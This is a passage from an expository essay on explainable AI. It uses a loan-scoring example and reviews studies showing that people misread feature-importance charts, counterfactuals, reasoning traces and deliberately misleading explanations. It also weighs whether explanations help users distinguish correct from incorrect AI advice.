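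Explanations can also cause harm. Vaassen notes that if GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs and everyone knew it, students might join just to get a job. The clubs could then become worse at teaching debate, and membership would indicate less about a candidate. Publishing the criteria may also help people who can afford to meet them, for instance by attending an expensive private university. Vaassen therefore does not think that transparency outweighs every harm it might cause.

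People who judge transparency by the decisions it makes possible can accept much of this. They can treat the student's choice of courses or the applicant's decision to appeal as the decision that matters, and measure whether explanations improve it. Both sides also want information people can use, and neither thinks understandable output is enough.

They differ on the bank's second note. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the system is right 90% of the time and the officer 80%. An officer who has always followed her own judgement would raise her accuracy by ten percentage points if she accepted every score. If the second note persuaded her to do so, it would have a high behavioural value. Someone who cared only about the quality of decisions would have to recommend it, while someone who also required the improvement to come from correct beliefs would first ask what the officer had learned.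 On Klenk's view, the note would be manipulative whatever she had learned, because the bank chose it without caring whether she learned anything. The bank could avoid the problem by telling her how often the system and officers like her are right, and letting her decide what to do.

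## Do people read understandable explanations correctly?

The loan officer's file contains two facts about the score of 41. A short credit history lowered it by 12 points, and 4,000 more in yearly income would lead to approval. Both facts are true and easy to follow, but an officer could still draw conclusions from them that they do not support:

| What the officer concludes | The mistake |
|---|---|
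| Credit history matters most for all applicants. | Generalising from one applicant to everybody |
| A longer credit history would bring approval. | Confusing a feature's contribution to the score with the effect of changing it |
| Income outweighs debt. | Confusing the smallest sufficient change with the most important feature |
| Short credit histories cause people to default. | Confusing a pattern in the system with a cause in the world |

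Each of these is an out-of-scope inference. Some of them may even be true, but the officer would need other evidence to know that.

The conclusion about a longer history is especially tempting, because 41 plus 12 is 53, which is more than the 50 the bank requires. To see why the sum can mislead, suppose the software compares this applicant with a typical one, who has a long credit history, low debt and an average income. The applicant also has an average income, but a short history and high debt. With an average income, the system gives these scores:

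| Credit history | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Low | 65 |
| Short | Low | 45 |
| Long | High | 45 |
| Short | High | 41 |

A short history lowers the score by 20 points if debt is low and by only 4 if debt is high. The usual attribution method averages these two figures, which gives the 12 points in the file. But this applicant has high debt, so a longer history would raise the score only to 45, and the bank would still refuse the loan.

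The same calculation gives debt a contribution of −12. Income contributed nothing, because the applicant's income is average. Income appears in the counterfactual only because the software found that a raise of 4,000 was the smallest change that reached 50. An officer who concluded that income affected this score more than debt did would be wrong.

The conclusion about default has a different flaw. Young people tend to have short credit histories, and they may also have less secure jobs and smaller savings. If their jobs and savings cause the missed payments, a short history predicts default without causing it, and opening a credit card early to lengthen the record would not make an applicant a safer borrower.

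### The clearest explanations were among the most misread

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2025 journal article by Xuan, Small and colleagues, tested how often people make such mistakes. It gave 200 online participants one of four types of explanation. Some saw the structure of the model itself, and others saw a decision surface, a chart divided into regions where the model gives one answer or the other. The remaining two types were counterfactuals and feature importance. Both models were transparent, so the explanations could describe them faithfully, and false explanations could not account for mistaken conclusions.

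The participants had to recognise what they could conclude from an explanation and what they could not. Most studies of understanding test only the first. Someone who can read off the 12 points would pass such a test, even if they also believed that a longer history would lead to approval.

Feature importance and decision surfaces were highly understandable, but participants were also exceptionally prone to misreading them by inferring things the explanations did not contain. Participants' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on information the explanations did contain, but they tended to be overconfident when they misread an explanation.

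One possible reason, which the study does not establish, is that people stop to wonder what an explanation means when it is difficult but not when it is clear. The results still limit what Rudin's inherently interpretable models can achieve, because people can conclude too much even from a faithful explanation. An officer who adds up a scorecard by hand might believe just as firmly that short histories cause default.

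### What readers do when the answer is missing

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked more closely at how people reach such conclusions. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees considered the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had given Alex a score of 31, and approval required 50.

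They saw three explanations of this score, one at a time. One was a feature-importance chart, and one was a counterfactual. The third was a set of curves, each of which showed how Alex's score would change if a single feature changed and everything else stayed the same. Researchers call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. After two minutes with each explanation, the interviewees had to answer four questions from that explanation alone:

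- Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score?
- Did the current value of a certain feature raise or lower the score?
- Would the score go up or down if that feature increased?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

None of the explanations could answer all four. The interviewees generally understood what an explanation did contain, but when it lacked the answer they rarely noticed. They gave an answer anyway:

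| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Interviewees who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How the score would respond to an increase | 4 of 9 |
| Feature importance | What Alex should change | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a current value raised or lowered the score | 4 of 9 |
| ICE curves | Which features mattered most | 9 of 9 |
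| ICE curves | Whether a current value raised or lowered the score | 6 of 9 |
| ICE curves | That the same trends hold for other applicants | 9 of 9 |

When asked how they had reached an answer, the interviewees described a reasonable-sounding rule for reading the explanation. One saw that three features had contributed negatively and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Another assumed that the feature with the steepest curve was the most important. A steep curve does mean that changing the feature would make a large difference, but if Alex's payment record is already about average, it may have contributed little to the 31.

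All nine also assumed that they could add the gains from several curves to work out what Alex should do. This can fail when one feature changes the effect of another, as in the bank's table of scores. There, a longer history alone adds 4 points and lower debt alone adds 4, so adding the gains gives a total of 49 and suggests a refusal. Both changes together would bring the applicant's score to 65.

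Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, a term from software engineering. Programmers say that a simplification leaks when people cannot use it properly without knowing about the complicated machinery it hides. A feature-importance chart hides the averaging behind its numbers. The chart is adequate for people who only want to know what lowered a score, but it leaks when they want to know what to change, because they then need to know about the averaging. The interviewees filled this gap with their own assumptions.

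The interviewees next saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained the answers to all four questions, but this did not reliably correct their mistakes. They tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One had ranked the features by their curves and, when the feature-importance chart seemed to agree, took this as proof that curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the chart and ignored it.

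A chatbot that answered interviewees' questions with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. One interviewee read about feature importance but still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had provided the right chart, but it had not mentioned that the counterfactual could not show which features were important.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025), which came out between *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* and these interviews, suggests pairing explanations so that the second clears up misconceptions the first is likely to create. A pair chosen this way might do better than the three charts the interviewees saw, which were not selected to correct a particular mistake.

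### Stating the limits and supplying what is missing

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that responds when a question goes beyond the explanation on the screen. It states that the explanation cannot answer the question and why, then presents one that can. The design follows research suggesting that people need to hear both what is wrong with a misconception and what to believe instead before they give it up.

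They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom reported limited knowledge of AI. Half worked with feature importance and half with ICE curves. In each half, one group received only the explanation and a short note on what it communicated. A second group could also question a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third could question the full chatbot, which also supplied the missing explanation. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The explanation did not contain the answers to six of the questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

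| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and missing explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With only the explanation, people who saw the curves recognised an unanswerable question about one time in six. That is worse than picking options at random, so they were avoiding the right response. The full chatbot improved recognition by 37 percentage points for feature importance and 44 for the curves. These are large effects, but people still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

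People seem to have learned something about what the explanations mean, rather than just to answer "cannot tell" more often. If they had only learned to give that answer, they should have got more of the answerable questions wrong. Instead, they got more of them right for feature importance with either chatbot, and for the curves the full version raised accuracy on these questions by 13.4 points.

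It is harder to tell how much the chatbot users learned, because they spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot and had instructions to find out what the explanation could and could not provide. Their suggested questions also closely resembled the test, for example whether a better payment rate would raise the applicant's score, and the group without a chatbot had no comparable practice. The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative because their users spent similar amounts of time and had similar instructions. Supplying the missing explanation as well as stating the limits improved recognition by a further 16 points for feature importance and 26 for the curves.

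The trial had no group that received extra explanations without a statement of limits, so the claim that more explanations are not enough rests on the nine interviews. In those interviews, people committed to an answer before they saw the rest of the explanations. Readers who see several explanations from the start might use them better.

Some answers that the test marks wrong may be reasonable in practice. Suppose somebody sees that a poor payment record lowered Alex's score and concludes that a better record would raise it. The test marks this answer wrong because it does not follow from the chart alone, but anyone who knows a little about banks would conclude the same, and they would probably be right. In daily work, combining an explanation with general knowledge is often sensible, so the error rates in the trial overstate how many false beliefs people would form. The rates measure how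 often people fail to notice that part of their conclusion comes from outside the explanation. An officer who notices this can check the assumption, for instance by having the software recalculate the score with a better payment record.

These results count against the strong claim that an honest and understandable output is sufficient. If that claim were true, people who understand an explanation would draw few out-of-scope inferences. All nine interviewees correctly read the feature-importance chart for the two things it shows, but several misread it for something else a moment later. A defender could reply that nobody fully understands an explanation without knowing its limits. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the bank would then have to add a statement such as "A longer history alone would raise this score to 45" to the line about the 12 points, and test whether its officers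 draw the right conclusion from it. Whether misreadings also lead to worse decisions is a separate question, since an officer can misunderstand a chart and still be right about the loan.

### Why a partial explanation feels complete

People overrate how well they understand complicated things, a form of overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday devices, tried to explain how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings. The effect is much weaker for facts such as the names of capitals, probably because people can tell whether they know a name, whereas it is less obvious what a complete explanation of a bicycle would include.

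Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a loan website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the AI's estimate of the risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could call up more requests or enter an invented one to see what the system would predict. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part online alone.

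The participants rated their understanding of the system on a scale from 1 to 7 at several points. The online group gave these average ratings:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the system works | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new cases | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 |

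The explanations made people feel that they understood the system better, but they learned much less than they thought. On a test of eight questions, the online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated group 2.85, above the 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

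Having to explain the system significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, which spent longer on the task. The online group noticed nothing until they saw their results. A loan officer who reads explanations alone and in a hurry may never learn which of her beliefs about the system are wrong.

Chromik and colleagues also asked six of the moderated participants to think aloud. They looked for general rules in the individual cases and remembered striking examples, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk. They sometimes missed that another detail, such as gender, had also affected the prediction. Some assumed that an effect must always run in one direction, so if having two dependants raised the risk, having none should lower it. When they met a case that broke the pattern, they judged the system illogical.

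The officer makes the same generalization from one applicant to everybody when she decides that credit history always matters most. However, the experiment does not show that explanations made anyone's understanding worse, because everybody saw them before the test and there was no group without them for comparison. Part of the final drop may also have been a reaction to a disappointing mark on a hard test.

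Overconfidence helps explain why readers don't notice gaps in an explanation. Jacovi and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, suggest that people fill these gaps with the ideas they use to make sense of each other. When a colleague refuses a loan and mentions the short credit history, listeners automatically infer the rest, such as what she took the history to mean and what would have changed her mind. An attribution from loan software identifies only the credit history. If readers treat it like the colleague's remark, they will infer the rest here too, although the software never produced it.

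On this account, the usefulness of an explanation depends on what people take from it as well as on what it contains, and designers can reduce misunderstanding by finding out which parts a method leaves readers to fill in. Jacovi and colleagues argue for this by comparing existing methods with the concepts people use, but do not measure how often readers fill in a particular missing part. Still, their account fits the interviews well. Most interviewees took the features in a counterfactual to be the important ones. That is a fair assumption when a person gives advice, since a colleague who advises someone to earn more presumably thinks income is the main problem. But search software returns the smallest change it found, which may not involve the most important feature.

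Specialists misread explanations too, despite their training. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to learn how they used tools meant to help them find faults in data and models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Chromik and colleagues summarise the problem as taking the charts at face value and relying on quick impressions where careful analysis was needed. Some participants probably assumed that a widely used tool must be showing them something sensible.

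Training can still help. People in the 2026 trial improved after a few minutes of practice with a chatbot that responded to their own questions. The loan officer needs to know what a particular chart leaves out, but doesn't need general expertise in machine learning. The chatbot needs checking, though. In a sample of 100 questions, it chose the right tool 83% of the time, so it sometimes presented an unsuitable explanation as confidently as a suitable one.

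### Reading a model's written reasoning

A paragraph of reasoning from a language model seems easier to read than a chart, because everybody has followed an argument. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell how the steps in such a text depend on each other. They altered the text and observed what changed to find out which earlier steps actually influenced a later one. They then asked people to identify the influential step.

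Participants answered 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Even when most of them chose the same answer, it was right only 42% of the time, so they often shared the same mistaken understanding of how the reasoning worked.

In the riddle about the coffee bean, the reasoning system tried a pencil and a candle before it found the answer. It might have given the same answer without the candle, and the word "therefore" between two sentences of a model's text does not guarantee that the second depends on the first. But readers naturally assume that the system moved on to each new idea because it had ruled out the last one, as a person usually would have.

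The study examines only how the steps influence each other. A reader can still check whether the argument in the text is sound, which is enough for people who value justification over insight into the system. Readers make a mistake when they treat the text as a record of what the model did.

### Empty and deceptive explanations

The explanations in the chart experiments all contained real information, and nobody designed them to mislead. Other explanations affect people without informing them. In the library experiment that Weller recounts, "I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real reason. Eiband and colleagues (2019) report a similar experiment with AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals. One group got no explanation, one got a real explanation, and one got a sentence that looked like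 an explanation but contained no information about the recommendation. People who got the empty sentence trusted the system about as much as those who got the real explanation.

With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so the result is suggestive at best. It also concerns a different problem from misreading. Someone who trusts the system more because of an empty sentence need not have drawn any false conclusion from it, and reading the sentence better would not tell them more. To fix this, a bank would have to replace the sentence, because a note on its limits would help only if it admitted that the sentence contained none of the information an officer would want.

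Deceptive explanations are worse, because they contain enough truth to pass some checks. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How Do I Fool You?"*, considered a system that used race and gender to help decide who should get bail. They constructed explanations that closely matched the system's outputs but cited features correlated with race and gender instead of race and gender themselves. People with legal expertise were much more willing to trust the system when they saw one of these explanations than when they saw one that revealed the use of race and gender.

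Readers who conclude that the bail system ignores race infer more than such an explanation supports. But it would be odd to blame them, since somebody designed the explanation to lead them to that conclusion. On Klenk's view this is manipulation, and training people to read more carefully would wrongly put the burden on readers instead of the designer.

An honest bank could end up with the same explanation by accident. If it used software to find the simplest rules that matched the scores, and a rule about postcodes matched slightly better than a rule about race, the officer would see the postcode rule. The officer couldn't tell from the screen whether this was an accident or a deliberate deception. An auditor with access to the system could at least find out whether it uses race by changing only an applicant's recorded race and checking whether the score changed.

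## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

An explanation may not improve people's decisions, even if they read it correctly. If their decisions do improve, the explanation may have made them more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, or better at telling the two apart. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects if they count only correct decisions.

Suppose a bank's system recommends approving or refusing each loan. Without explanations, the officers accept 70% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. The bank tries out a persuasive explanation, which makes the officers accept 10 percentage points more of everything, and an informative one, which cuts their acceptance of wrong recommendations to 20% and changes nothing else. If the system is right in a share *r* of cases, and the officers accept a share *a* of its right recommendations and a share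 *b* of its wrong ones, then

share of correct decisions = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*)

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if the system is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66% | 58% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| Informative explanation | 70% | 20% | 72% | 76% |

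The two explanations look equally good as long as the system is right 80% of the time. If a recession then makes it much less reliable, officers with the persuasive explanation do worse than officers with none. The persuasive explanation raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice by 10 points each. This changes the share of correct decisions by 10 × (2*r* − 1) points, where *r* is the share of cases the system gets right, so it is a gain only when the system is right more than half the time. Researchers can avoid being misled by comparing the two acceptance rates directly, since the gap between them stays at 20 points with the persuasive explanation and grows to 50 with the informative one.

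### Five ways to present the same answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both rates. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them knew too little to solve. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and judged whether each answer was right. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

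Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's full written reasoning (its "trace"), a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards. Because half of the answers were wrong, people could not improve their scores just by accepting more answers; they had to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

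| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answers, and about as many wrong ones. (Other figures in the paper imply that they accepted 55% of wrong answers instead of 54%, and the answer-only group 53%, which is also a tiny difference.) Full reasoning and two-sided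 arguments tied for the most correct judgements, at 60.4%. "Persuasive but not informative" fits the one-sided argument better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right ones by more.

All of these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. With samples of that size, a seven-point difference in either rate, such as the drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%, would turn up by chance about one time in three even if the presentation had no effect. The widening of the gap by about 15 points is less likely to be due to chance, but it could be.

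If the figures are roughly right, the choice between full reasoning and two-sided arguments depends on which mistakes matter more. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people shown the full reasoning would reject 25 right ones and accept 54 wrong ones, while people shown two-sided arguments would reject 32 and accept 47. Both groups would make 79 mistakes, but a hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis worse than a needless second opinion should prefer two-sided arguments.

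Participants also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument got the most positive ratings (83%), although the model that answered the question had not written it. The full reasoning got the fewest (56.5%). People who found the full reasoning helpful judged the answer correct 87% of the time, compared with 36% for people who didn't. But those who didn't find it helpful more often judged correctly whether the answer was right, in 67% of cases against 56%. Perhaps muddled reasoning is a sign of a wrong answer, and people noticed. However, they rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

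### What earlier experiments found

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined the suspicion that explanations mainly increase acceptance of AI advice. In earlier studies, explanations had improved people's decisions only when the AI alone did better than both the people and the best team of people and AI, as would be expected if explanations simply persuaded people to defer to a superior system. The paper therefore tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or AI alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

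*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed research up to mid-2023, combining 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. (Guo and colleagues call these 370 studies, but many are separate measurements from the same experiment.) On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

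This doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. The review compared experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and systems. Results varied enormously between experiments, so explanations may have helped in some and done harm in others. The review also didn't separate how often people accepted advice from how well they told good advice from bad.

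The same researchers have since built an automated review of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. They call the finding exploratory and warn against treating it as causal. Even if explanations did cause the gains, the reason could be that people accepted more advice from a system that was better than they were, not that they got better at telling good advice from bad. On average, people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone.

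An explanation can raise accuracy without containing any information. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the benefit of the real explanation may therefore not have come from which words it marked. The highlights may have made people trust the AI more or read more carefully.

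The same reanalysis covered data from Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. No explanation changed their accuracy by more than about two points. Guo and colleagues think they could have predicted this, because the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people's decisions did not already reflect. The hotel reviews left more room for improvement, because people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the text.

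### Logic questions and picture puzzles

More recent results depend heavily on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. All students saw its answers, and three of the four groups also saw additional information.

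| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. They scored 24 percentage points higher than students who saw only its answers. About 16 of these points came from agreeing with more right answers (60% of the questions, times a rise of 26.7 points) and 8 from correcting more wrong ones (40% of the questions, times 20 points). If the explanations had merely persuaded students to agree with the model, students would have corrected fewer wrong answers, so this is good evidence that explanations can help people tell good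 advice from bad. But the students still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

To correct a mistake by the model, a student had to reject its answer and then choose the right one. The explanations may therefore have helped partly by teaching students how to approach the question. That is a good way to improve a decision, but it differs from helping students judge whether advice is trustworthy.

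The benefit disappeared with picture puzzles, in which people work out which panel is missing from a grid of shapes. Cohen and colleagues tested 100 students, again with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students without AI got 24.6% right. Those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether they saw only its answer or also an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities, and the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Students who read a language model's explanation agreed with 84% of its right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones.

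In a smaller experiment, 27 students first solved such puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not. A bank that judged explanations by how sure its officers felt could therefore wrongly conclude that they helped.

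Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with the LSAT questions and not the puzzles because a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem. A student can compare each step of an argument with the text of an LSAT question, but has to translate a sentence about rotating triangles back into a picture. The quality of the explanations probably differed too. The puzzle explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes had to supply the counts. Even explanations of the same questions can differ a lot. The expert explanations for the LSAT, which came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier work, helped much less than the new model's. The experiments varied too many things at once to show which of them mattered. Each group had only 20 students, and the result on correcting mistakes depends on one model's arguments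 for four wrong answers.

Whether probabilities help also depends on the task. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was clearly more probable than the others, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so students could learn little from a high probability.

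People's existing knowledge of the task also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. With pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement. If so, explanations are likely to be least effective for the people who most need advice.

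### Explanations written to persuade

LSAT questions and puzzles are not much like loan applications, where someone has to predict what a person will do from a table of facts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with tasks of this kind. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course, from facts such as study time and absences, or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Some saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw a short text by the language model GPT-4o that defended the prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

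On average, none of the texts noticeably changed accuracy, though the researchers had expected the persuasive ones to make decisions worse. But people followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The persuasive text had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version seems to have put some people off.

People followed the AI more, and it was right about 70% of the time, yet they did no better. By the formula above, accuracy stays the same only if acceptance of wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones (0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3). An exploratory analysis points in that direction. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. The experiment could have missed a small change in accuracy, so the exact ratio means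 little. But there is no sign that the explanations helped people spot mistakes, even though participants, unlike most loan officers, learned after every decision whether they had been right.

These results count against Muralidharan and Savulescu's hope that arguments for wrong decisions will contain detectable mistakes. Suppose a student studies hard, has never failed a class, and fails this one anyway. An argument that the student would pass could use only true facts and weigh them sensibly, so it would contain no mistake to find even though the prediction turned out wrong.

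### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

Even when people could catch an AI's mistake, doing so may not be worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) considers both how hard a task is and how hard the explanation is to check. If checking takes as long as doing the task, a busy person might as well ignore the explanation and either trust the AI or work alone. If the task is hard and checking is easy, the explanation saves time, so people have a reason to use it. Using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance even without measures to make people think harder.

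An explanation can help people tell good advice from bad by making the advice easier to check. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to confirm this. If the AI also draws the path, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld turned this into a general claim. In *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), they argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. By "help" they mean something demanding, which is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful in this sense. In one of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is. Someone who gets 80% right alone would then get

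0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

or 82% right, by taking the AI's answer when it is correct and working alone otherwise.

Explanations help people tell good advice from bad when they show whether the advice is correct, and the same type of explanation can do this in one case but not another. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says Ulm, they can confirm the answer. If the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects, they still can't tell whether it is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Feature-importance explanations are usually more like the film review example. They may occasionally reveal a blatant error, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But often an AI is wrong for a plausible reason. Sometimes it is right for a bad reason,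 and people who then reject its reasoning also reject a correct answer.

Fok and Weld also think that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A person who can follow the path through the maze does not need to know how the AI found it. Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations would then apply mainly to other purposes, such as finding faults in a system or learning over time when to trust it.

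Fok and Weld support their claim with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known, and it is easier to see that an explanation allowed verification when one already knows that it helped.

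### Guo and colleagues' reply

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without revealing the right answer. If it is statistically related to the AI's mistakes, people can use it to learn when the AI is more likely to be wrong. In a made-up example, a bank's AI is right about 80% of loans, and the loan officer is right about 75%. The AI has no credit records from abroad, so its mistakes more often involve people with short recorded histories. It gives credit history as the main reason for 30% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones.

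| Main reason given | Share of all cases | Chance that the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.24 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 67% |
| Anything else | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 0.56 ÷ 0.64 = 87.5% |

The officer cannot verify any of these recommendations, since nobody knows yet who will repay. But if she is right 75% of the time in both kinds of case, she should trust herself when the main reason is credit history and follow the system otherwise. She would then be right in

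0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.83

or 83% of cases, which is better than either she or the system would do alone. Taken strictly, Fok and Weld's claim is therefore false even by their own demanding standard.

The claim may still be a good description of what usually happens. The officer in the example needs to know how often the system is right when it gives a particular reason, and banks rarely tell their staff this. Without those figures, she would have to notice the pattern over hundreds of loans, many of which she never hears about again. Fok and Weld say that verification comes in degrees, so they could also reply that a reason to doubt the system is a weak form of it. But if anything that changes the odds that the advice is right counts as verification, their claim becomes almost trivial.

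Part of the disagreement is about what counts as help. Random highlighting in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 points, so it had a positive behavioural value by Guo and colleagues' measure, even though it did not let anyone verify the advice. Fok and Weld would attribute such a gain to blind trust in a better system, and ask why the bank or website does not automate the decision.

The example also shows that discernment is limited when people predict the future. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation could have helped an officer accept the advice for one and reject it for the other. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance by whether it made sense to expect the AI to do better than the person, instead of by how each case turned out. By that standard, the officer who follows the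 system unless its reason is credit history relies on it appropriately, even though some of those loans will go bad. The gap between the acceptance rates is still worth measuring, because luck largely cancels out over many cases. But the gap will be smaller for loans than for mazes, and a small gap does not by itself mean that an explanation is bad.

### Sources, contradictions and evidence

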